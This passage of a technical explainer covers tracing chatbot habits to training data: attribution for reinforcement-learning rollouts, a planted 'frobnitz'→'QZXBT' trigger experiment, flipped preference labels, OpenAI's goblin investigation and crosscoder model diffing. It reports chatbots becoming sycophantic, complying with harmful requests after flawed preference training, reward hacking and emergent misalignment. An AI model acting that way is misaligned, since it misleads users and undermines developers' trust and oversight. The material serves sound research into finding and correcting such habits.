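Scale adds to the difficulty. LoRIF's largest test covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of at most 512 tokens each, or under 2 billion tokens in total, while the pre-training of Instella-MoE used 7.1 trillion. The stored gradients are also specific to one checkpoint. Preparing them for OLMo-3-7B took 72 hours on a single graphics chip, and Cursor's fastest loop could release 14 new checkpoints in that time. More chips would shorten the preparation, and gradients from a slightly older checkpoint might still give fairly accurate results, but that would need testing.

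All of these methods need the training data, and most also need the weights. The companies behind the large commercial chatbots publish neither, so only they could trace the kettle answer this way. Independent researchers work on models such as Pythia, OLMo and Apertus, whose developers release both. If the weights are public but the data is secret, an outsider can still compute a suspected page's gradient and score the page against the response. The score estimates what the page would have contributed if the developer had trained on it, but it can't show that the developer did.

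## Tracing behaviour learned from rewards and user feedback

The kettle chatbot may give one definite period because graders scored such answers higher than answers that mentioned a conflict between the help pages. Tracing this habit means looking at rollouts, the responses that a model generates and is scored on during reinforcement learning. An analyst would like to identify the rollouts that taught the habit, as one might identify a web page that taught a fact. Rollouts differ from a web page that existed before training because the model produces them itself and changes each time it trains on them.

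### Why the training data is not fixed

Suppose that a chatbot initially gives a definite answer to 10% of conflicting questions. In the first round of training, it generates 20 responses to such questions. Two are definite, both score well, and the update raises the chance of a definite answer to 20%. The second round then contains about four definite answers, which push the chance up again. If the first round had contained none, the chance would have stayed near 10%, and the second round would have contained about two. The two early definite answers therefore affected the weights both directly and indirectly, by leading the model to generate more definite answers in later training.

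Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, call this a circular dependency between data and model, and it makes leave-one-out retraining ambiguous. If an analyst deletes the two early rollouts from the log and retrains on the rest, the new model still learns from all four definite answers in the second round, though the original model would probably have given only two without the deleted rollouts. If the analyst instead reruns the training with freshly generated responses, the comparison includes this indirect effect, but each group of rollouts needs a whole training run, and chance alone will make the two runs differ.

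Estimates that need less computation have the same problem. Influence functions assume a fixed dataset, which this kind of training doesn't have. TracIn accounts only for how each example changed the weights, not for how it affected which examples came later. This effect is hard to add to the formula because the model samples its tokens at random, and sampling has no gradient. Hu and colleagues warn that the error from ignoring it may grow exponentially from round to round.

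When a model learns from live feedback, as in Cursor's loop, even a complete rerun of its training would not establish what caused a behaviour, because nobody knows how programmers would have reacted to a checkpoint they never used.

### One training round at a time

Within a single round, the data is fixed. The model generates a batch of rollouts with its current weights, then trains on that batch for several steps before generating more. Hu and colleagues therefore ask only how each record in the batch contributed to that round's update. They work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model can change in one round.

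A record contains a situation $s$, the model's action $a$, the reward, and an advantage $\hat A$, which estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. If a response scores 0.8 where the expected score was 0.5, its advantage is about 0.3. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The framework offers two target functions, depending on what the analyst wants to explain:

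$$f_{\text{action}}(\Theta) = \log \pi_\Theta(a \mid s)$$

$$f_{\text{return}}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\Theta_k}}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log \pi_\Theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The action target is used to study a particular behaviour, such as answering "30 days" when the help pages disagree, while the return target is used to study how well the model does overall. The return target rises when the model gives more probability to actions with a positive advantage and less to those with a negative one. It is an average over the batch itself, which the model generated with its weights at the start of the round, $\Theta_k$.

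The score of record $z_i$ is then

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\,z_i \in \mathcal{B}_j} \nabla f(\Theta_j)^\top\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\Theta_j, z_i),$$

where the sum covers the steps $j$ in which the model trained on that record, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the quantity that PPO tries to increase. This is TracIn confined to one round. A positive score means that training on the record pushed the weights in a direction that raises the target.

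Hu and colleagues tried this mostly on small games and simulated vehicles. In FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid, the records that most reduced the return had wrong advantage estimates, positive for some poor moves and negative for some good ones. The researchers checked the estimates by playing on from the same position many times and averaging the results. For a large share of the harmful records, the average had the opposite sign from the estimate, and the errors were also large.

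A wrong advantage estimate is a different fault from a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. If graders consistently prefer "30 days" to an honest account of the conflict, the advantage estimates can be accurate, and the return target will count rollouts that answer "30 days" as helpful, so an analyst studying this habit needs the action target.

Which training records appear most influential also depends on the round the analyst examines. In a driving simulation, researchers followed one habit, slowing down behind another car, as it formed. Early on, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, they were records of situations similar to the one under study. Once the model had learned the habit, most influence scores were close to zero and largely noise. An analyst who examines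 a chatbot only after users notice a habit may therefore have missed the rounds that could explain it.

Some evidence suggests that the scores track real effects. When the researchers removed the records with negative return scores from one round and repeated that round from the same starting weights, performance consistently improved. They then built a filtering algorithm on this result. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) adapts the approach to language models that solve mathematics and physics problems. It scores each rollout by whether it pushes the weights in the same direction as a fixed set of worked solutions that people prefer. These scores help a developer decide what to train on, but they don't explain a particular habit.

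Because each score covers only one round, it leaves out the indirect effect. In the kettle example, the second round's scores could show that four definite answers strengthened the habit, but not that two of those answers existed only because of the first round. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that, mainly for this reason, their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

### BehaviorTrace: a test with a planted cause

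In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit with a known cause to test whether gradient methods can find the responsible rollouts in a whole training run. The paper comes with BehaviorTrace, a free set of programs for running such tests.

The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the habit was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal first trained the model on ten supervised examples of this for 200 steps, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward if they contained QZXBT. A good method should identify the rollouts that earned the bonus as the cause. Nautiyal did this three times, changing only the seed. The finished models produced QZXBT on 20, 8 and 14 of 20 test prompts, so the strength of the habit varied a great deal.

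Retraining confirmed that the bonus mattered. In a closely matched earlier set-up, in which the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal retrained the model without the boosted rollouts. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs. Removing an equal number of other rollouts at random left the share unchanged every time. Even in the run with the largest drop, the model still produced QZXBT about 65% of the time, because the supervised examples had already taught it the association.

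Nautiyal then used the main set-up to test whether attribution scores could identify the boosted rollouts. For n boosted rollouts, the table shows what share of the n top-ranked rollouts were boosted.

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that looks for the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random order | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
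| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The targeted methods, which include versions of TracIn and TRAK, scored well above chance. But ranking steps by the size of their gradients, which uses no information about QZXBT, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every targeted method in two of the three runs.

The bonus made gradients larger in the steps where it applied because of how the training algorithm compares rewards. Nautiyal used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates a group of responses to each prompt, here four. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four responses contain QZXBT and would otherwise score the same. Without a bonus, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If two of them get a bonus of 8, the average rises by 4 and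 the standard deviation is 4, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A method could therefore find the steps where the bonus applied by their larger gradients, without detecting anything about the behaviour.

These scores also used one gradient for each training step, shared by all the rollouts in that step, so they couldn't separate boosted rollouts from others in the same step. When Nautiyal looked only at the early steps that had trained the model, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, so the methods had identified when the model was learning but not which rollouts it was learning from.

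A baseline that uses only the most recent rollouts, modelled on the framework of Hu and colleagues, scored zero because the bonus had ended 800 steps before training did. The framework was designed to explain one round at a time, so this isn't a fair test of it, but the result shows how much an explanation of the last round can miss.

### Results that changed from run to run

To compare individual rollouts, Nautiyal generated fresh responses from a checkpoint at step 100 and computed a separate gradient for each. Nautiyal scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a response with QZXBT above one without it from the same group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

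Another confound here was that 82% to 93% of the responses already contained QZXBT by step 100, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned to their words did at least as well as every gradient method on the same responses. In the third run, for example, this fluency ranking scored 0.724 and the best targeted gradient method scored 0.669.

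After a correction for fluency, the results were as follows:

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient, compared with the behaviour | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Taken alone, the second run suggests that direction identifies the responsible rollouts and size doesn't, while the first run suggests the opposite. No run met the standard for success that Nautiyal had set in advance. When the same checkpoint from the second run generated a new set of responses, the score for direction dropped from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. The usual margin of error doesn't capture this variation because it is calculated from one set of responses.

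Only one signal was consistent across all three runs. Nautiyal took the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone, instead of the whole response, and compared it with a target built from places where the model had written QZXBT itself. The cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. With a target built by putting QZXBT at the start of an artificial reply, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111, so a target from the wrong context can mislead. These results suggest scoring only the few words that express a behaviour, because the rest of a long response obscures their signal. However, some agreement is expected because both gradients come from producing the same word, and the test did not show that token-level scores can find the boosted rollouts.

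The study, by one independent researcher, covers one small model, one training algorithm and one nonsense word that a simple text search could find. The model first learned the habit from supervised examples, and reinforcement learning only strengthened it. The retraining runs also predate Nautiyal's checks that each run had started afresh and finished properly. These limits make the study weak evidence about how attribution would perform on a commercial chatbot. They matter less for its warning about method, because the planted habit should have been easy to trace. A method said to trace a habit to particular rollouts should at least do better than gradient size and fluency, over several seeds and several sets of responses.

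### Preference data is easier to search

Not all learning from feedback is circular. Developers often collect comparisons between pairs of responses before training, and this preference data stays fixed. They may use it to train a reward model, or to train the chatbot itself with direct preference optimization (DPO).

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence scores to search for biased or wrong labels in the comparisons behind a reward model. They reversed about 4% of the labels in 15,000 human comparisons to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Using the scores, they detected the altered labels with an AUC of 0.711. In a separate test with labels that favoured long responses, the AUC was 0.8. They also scored the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the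 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

The method needs a set of comparisons without the bias being studied, though 50 can be enough. It explains the reward model's scores, but researchers still have to show that those scores changed the chatbot.

### A cause concentrated in some of the examples

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a chatbot's behaviour back to its preference data, then tested the result by retraining. They studied OLMo 2 7B, whose developers used 378,341 preference pairs for DPO. The model almost always refused harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Nobody had planted this habit, and the researchers noticed it when they grouped changes in the model's responses by the training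 pairs that pointed in the same direction.

Their method compares activations instead of gradients. For a prompt $p$ that the model answers differently after training, they feed both responses through the old model and subtract the average activations. They do the same for the accepted response $r_d^+$ and the rejected response $r_d^-$ in each training pair $d$:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_{\text{new}}) - \bar a(p, r_{\text{old}}), \qquad v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-)$$

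A pair's score is the cosine between $v_d$ and $v_{\text{behaviour}}$. A high score means the pair pushed the model in roughly the direction its behaviour changed. The researchers averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30.

Many of the highest-scoring pairs were plainly mislabelled, because the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers altered the data in several ways, repeated the DPO stage after each change, and measured how often the model complied with 120 harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction.

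| Change to the preference data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap them in the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 1.66% |
| Remove all pairs from four suspect source models | 1.17% |

Removing the high-scoring pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Part of the 78% reduction comes from swapping labels at all, since swapping those of random pairs also had an effect. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by about four points. The last row is based on which of 20 other language models wrote each response. A few of these models had supplied an unusually large share of the suspect pairs, and leaving out four of them altogether reduced the behaviour by 85%.

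With only 3,000 pairs removed, a gradient method and a language model that rated toxicity both did better than this method. The researchers studied one behaviour in one family of models and did not test the method on reinforcement learning.

### A cause spread over the whole dataset

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to another habit, with little success. They asked models factual multiple-choice questions and then objected to correct answers, for example with "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer about 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

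The preference data contained no obvious lesson in sycophancy. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, none of which showed the model abandoning a right answer. Removing as many as 60,000 high-scoring pairs had little effect on sycophancy. The researchers also used a different method to select the 25,000 pairs that should teach it most strongly, but training on them raised sycophancy by less than three percentage points more than training on 25,000 random pairs. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without removing the behaviour.

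The sycophancy apparently came from a difference between the models that wrote the training responses. In half of the main dataset, Qwen3-32B had written all the accepted responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had written all the rejected ones. On the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. DPO trains a model on the difference between accepted and rejected responses, so it could pass on the larger model's tendency even though each pair looked neutral.

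To test this, the researchers trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. If $s_C$ is the sycophancy rate of the teacher behind the accepted responses and $s_R$ the rate of the teacher behind the rejected ones, then

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

predicted the rate of the trained model well, with an $R^2$ of 0.76. The value is zero when the teachers are equally sycophantic and about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. The most convincing test used only the pairs from those two models. With the original labels, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. With the labels reversed, it gave in 0.6% of the time, far below where it had started.

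Ordinary supervised training on the accepted responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which also suggests that the contrast between accepted and rejected responses matters more than the text of the accepted ones. The more sycophantic teacher was often larger and more capable, so other differences between the teachers may partly explain the correlation. The trained models all had 7 or 8 billion weights, and the test covered only one kind of sycophancy.

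### A cause in the reward

A habit can also come from what the reward favours on average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

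where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training pursues it. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistaken customer 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.72, which raises the rate to about 40%. With $\beta = 2$, it reaches about 65%. No single rollout stands out as the cause, because the reward favours all the agreeing ones equally.

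Without tracing any training examples, an analyst can check whether a reward model scores agreeing with users above correcting them. The researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot generate several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses to choose from increased, the selected response agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The difference in average scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, although the experiment tested selection by the reward and not a full training run.

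Blank and colleagues found no similar tilt towards agreement in their preference data. Accepted responses agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the accepted one 10.6% of the time. Two chatbots can evidently acquire much the same habit in different ways, so an explanation of one chatbot's sycophancy can't be assumed to apply to another.

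### When a cause can be isolated

A habit's cause can be isolated in the training examples if removing a small, identifiable group of them weakens the habit much more than removing the same number at random. This was true of the OLMo 2 habit, where removing the 30,000 high-scoring pairs, 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%, compared with 13% for random pairs. Nautiyal's boosted rollouts are also such a group, although the attribution methods couldn't find them.

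The OLMo 3 habit fails the test because almost any large part of the dataset can substitute for the rest. With so many backup causes, there is no useful answer to which examples were responsible, but it is still useful to ask which teachers wrote the responses. When a cause is spread across many examples, it may still be possible to isolate it at a higher level, such as the source of the data, the rule for labelling it or the reward.

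A failed search does not show that a cause is diffuse, since the method may have missed the right examples. The evidence for OLMo 3 is stronger because random subsets produced the full effect. Finding plausible examples does not show that they caused the behaviour either. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow harmful task. They identified internal features that could switch the harmful behaviour on and off, then searched a million web documents for text that activates those features and found recurring stories about villains. Nautiyal points out that the experiments on the features were causal, but the link to the documents is a correlation.

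The kettle chatbot's preference for definite answers probably comes from thousands of scores, most of them reasonable, since customers usually want a short, definite answer. The developer could have the reward model score many definite answers and many that mention the conflict, then compare the averages. If the definite ones score higher, the developer can change the grading, retrain from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared, and see whether the chatbot starts to mention conflicts.

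If a few faulty rewards might have caused the behaviour, the developer needs the original rollouts (the responses the model generated during training) and their scores. Nautiyal had to study newly generated responses because his training logs kept only hashes of the originals, short codes that can't be turned back into text.

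## Finding what an update changed by comparing versions

A developer can search rollouts or preference data for the cause of a habit only after somebody has noticed the habit. An update changes many things, and its developers may have intended only a few of them. To find the others, researchers compare the new version's responses or activations with the old version's. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one such search, which began with its models' mentions of goblins.

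### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several versions of the model behind ChatGPT. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

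With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise. This time OpenAI split the count by personality, a setting that changes the system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which leaves 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions for everything else. Mentions per response were therefore

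$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly, and suspected the training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions.

The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the rollouts with those words.

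This could explain the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt but not the third of mentions that occurred without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The rates can rise this way and still differ 78-fold. For example, if mentions go from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.013% to 0.038% without it, both rates triple, and the first is still about 78 times the second.

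Finally, developers reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a word that the reward has made common in rollouts can enter the fine-tuning data and become even more common. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

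### How strong each step is

| Step | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions rose after GPT-5.1 | Correlation | Users' questions or other parts of the product may have changed too |
| Mentions clustered under Nerdy | Correlation | The prompt alone may invite goblins, or people who choose Nerdy may ask about fantasy games more often |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Mechanism | The reward may have had too small an effect to explain the whole habit |
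| Mentions rose in parallel without the prompt | Correlation | Another part of training may have raised both rates |
| Recycled outputs carried the words into new training data | Mechanism | The route exists, but nobody knows how much it contributed |
| Mentions fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy | Intervention | This tests the personality setting, not the reward |

The reward audit is the most informative step because it compares responses to the same task, so differences in what users asked can't explain the result. The 76.2% figure leaves out the number of datasets and the strength of the preference. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If creatures had made no difference to the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would come out positive only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few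 datasets.

OpenAI's account doesn't include a training run that leaves out the Nerdy reward and keeps everything else the same, which would show how many goblins the reward caused with and without the prompt. The explanation is convincing as a chain of inference, but outsiders can't check it because the user traffic, rollouts, reward scores and fine-tuning data are private.

### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

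OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did even without that personality, so the Nerdy prompt can't have been the only cause.

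When OpenAI's employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction barred the model from talking about any of several listed creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

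OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone with access can run GPT-5.5 both ways and compare the responses. This tests only whether the instruction works, not where the habit came from. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, that won't show whether the new rewards or the filtered data caused it, because OpenAI changed both.

### How far a habit spreads from its prompt

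Outside researchers have tested one part of the explanation, the claim that a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "Goblin". Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, and the researchers then tested the model under the others. With three further habits, this made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they calculated

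$$\text{narrowness} = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}.$$

Narrowness is the percentage of answers containing "Goblin" under a model's training prompt minus the average percentage under other prompts. A model with rates of 95% and 35% has a narrowness of 60 percentage points. The goblin habit spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". After training under a playful prompt, narrowness was 61.9 points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the average rate under other prompts was at most about 38%.

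The researchers could partly predict the spread before training by measuring how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their state with no added system prompt. The greater the distance, the more the habit was confined to its prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They then reduced the distance by training the model, on unrelated web text, to respond under the playful prompt as it did by default. Habits learned afterwards were less narrow, at 51.3 points instead of 61.9 for the goblin habit and 5.6 instead of 26.0 for sycophancy.

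This makes OpenAI's claim that the habit spread more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with supervised examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's reward favoured a word that most responses lacked. They also suggest containing a habit during training by penalising changes in how the model responds under a reference prompt. In a reinforcement learning test, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

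### One set of features for two models

In its account, OpenAI describes counting words and comparing rewards, but not comparing activations. Comparing the internals of two versions is called model diffing. Separate sparse autoencoders for the two versions would differ partly by chance, so a crosscoder fits one set of features to both.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works. Both models process the same text $x$, and the crosscoder gives each feature $j$ a single strength $f_j(x)$. It then rebuilds each model's activations, using a separate direction for each model:

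$$\hat h^{\text{old}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

If the old model has no use for a feature, its direction $d_j^{\text{old}}$ should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{new}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{old}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{new}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{old}}\|)}\right)$$

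A feature scores 0.5 if its directions in the old and new models are equally long. A feature with no direction in the old model scores 1 and appears to be new. If the update had taught the kettle chatbot to prefer recent pages, an analyst might hope to find a feature for page dates with a score near 1.

### Features that only look new

The first crosscoders reported many new features that the old model already had. The fault lay in the penalty that kept the number of active features low:

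$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{new}}\|\big)$$

This can make a feature that is weak in the old model seem absent from it. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the new model and 0.3 in the old one, and take $f_j = 1$. For a concept of strength $c$, the crosscoder learns the length $d$ that minimises $(c-d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the new model's direction has length 0.6 and the old model's has length 0. The feature scores 1 on the comparison of lengths, even though the old model had the concept at 30% of its strength in the new model.

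The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept into two features. One shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$ to the penalty. Two separate features with directions of length 1, one only in the old model and one only in the new, add the same amount. The crosscoder can therefore represent a concept both models have as two features, one that seems to have disappeared and one that seems new. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched perfectly.

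They made two repairs in 2025. The first, latent scaling, checks a finished crosscoder by calculating how much of a supposedly new feature best fits each model's actual activations. The ratio of the two amounts is near 0 if the feature is new and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the example above, it would be 0.3. The second repair, BatchTopK, removes the penalty. The crosscoder instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of texts, so it is no longer penalized for keeping a weak direction, and duplicate features compete for places.

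The researchers compared both designs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original design marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the check. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder marked as exclusive passed, including features for requests about the model's own feelings, for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal.

To test whether the features mattered, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the BatchTopK features ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's output, and the other half closed 6%. All the features closed 78% of the gap over these tokens but 59% over whole responses, so the crosscoder missed much of what chat training had changed.

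These repairs don't fix every problem. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and current methods can't distinguish this from a new feature. They therefore advise treating features that seem exclusive to one version as hypotheses. Results can also depend on how many features the crosscoder has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known shared and exclusive factors. A crosscoder with 1,024 features for 700 factors reproduced a gap between shared and exclusive features that researchers had seen in real models. The gap disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors, so the gap seen in real models could come from the crosscoder rather than the models.

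### Finding the purpose of a fine-tune

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a narrow change contributes little to the total error in rebuilding activations, so the crosscoder spends its limited features on what both models share. Their version adds a term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the models:

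$$\big\|(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}) - (W^{\text{new}} - W^{\text{old}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the 80% of features that the design reserves for differences. The other 20% describe what the models share and can't contribute to this term. The researchers tried the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights, including models with false beliefs and one that had learned to like cats by training on lists of numbers. For each model, they examined the three features that seemed most specific to it. Changing some of these features brought out or suppressed the trained behaviour.

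Comparing activations directly takes far less work. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the averages into words, and also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned. For the model that liked cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats.

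The researchers gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. But the traces were weaker when the fine-tuning data was mixed with ordinary text, and with equal amounts of each, no agent identified the broad purpose on average. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The updates that chatbot companies release are probably more like this broad training than like training on a single topic such as cats.

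*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' scores, or logits, for every possible next token on ordinary text, without using activations. It then counts which tokens most often have the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" in texts that have nothing to do with baking. This may not show up in sampled responses, because a word can become much more likely and still be too unlikely to appear. The method outperformed activation differences at every mixture tested, even when the fine-tuning data was diluted with twice as much ordinary text. It also found words related to about a third of the biases that other researchers had planted in a model.

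When a provider replaces a model with one of a different design, the two models' activations don't correspond number for number. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B using a method that reserves some features for each model. As a check, the researchers translated a direction for sycophancy from one model to the other, and it made both models sycophantic in very similar ways.

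### Comparing responses

Users and outside auditors can usually compare only the two versions' responses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to both versions. A language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a claim, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge model then tested the claims on 500 new prompts, recording how often each claimed behaviour appeared and how often it appeared in the predicted version.

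This method found changes between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed by direct counting that the share of responses containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. A more complicated method that passed the responses through a sparse autoencoder found much the same differences but described them less usefully. For example, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up tables, rather than more tables.

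This method can miss a habit that rarely shows in responses. Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, and both instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The responses they collected never stated the assumption, and few of the prompts gave the model a chance to state it. The kettle shop would have the same problem if it tested an update only on everyday questions, because its two help pages rarely conflict. It would need to write some prompts in which the pages do conflict.

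### What would have caught the goblins

If "goblin" appeared in 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT responses before GPT-5.1, a rise of 175% would make that 2.75 in 10,000. In 1,000 responses from each version, the expected counts would be 0.1 before and 0.275 after, so an analyst would probably see no mentions. In a million responses from each version, the expected counts would be 100 and 275, a difference of about nine standard errors ($175/\sqrt{375}$). A program that compared the frequency of every word would have flagged "goblin" even if nobody had suspected it, but it would also have listed many harmless changes, such as in how often people in the news were named.

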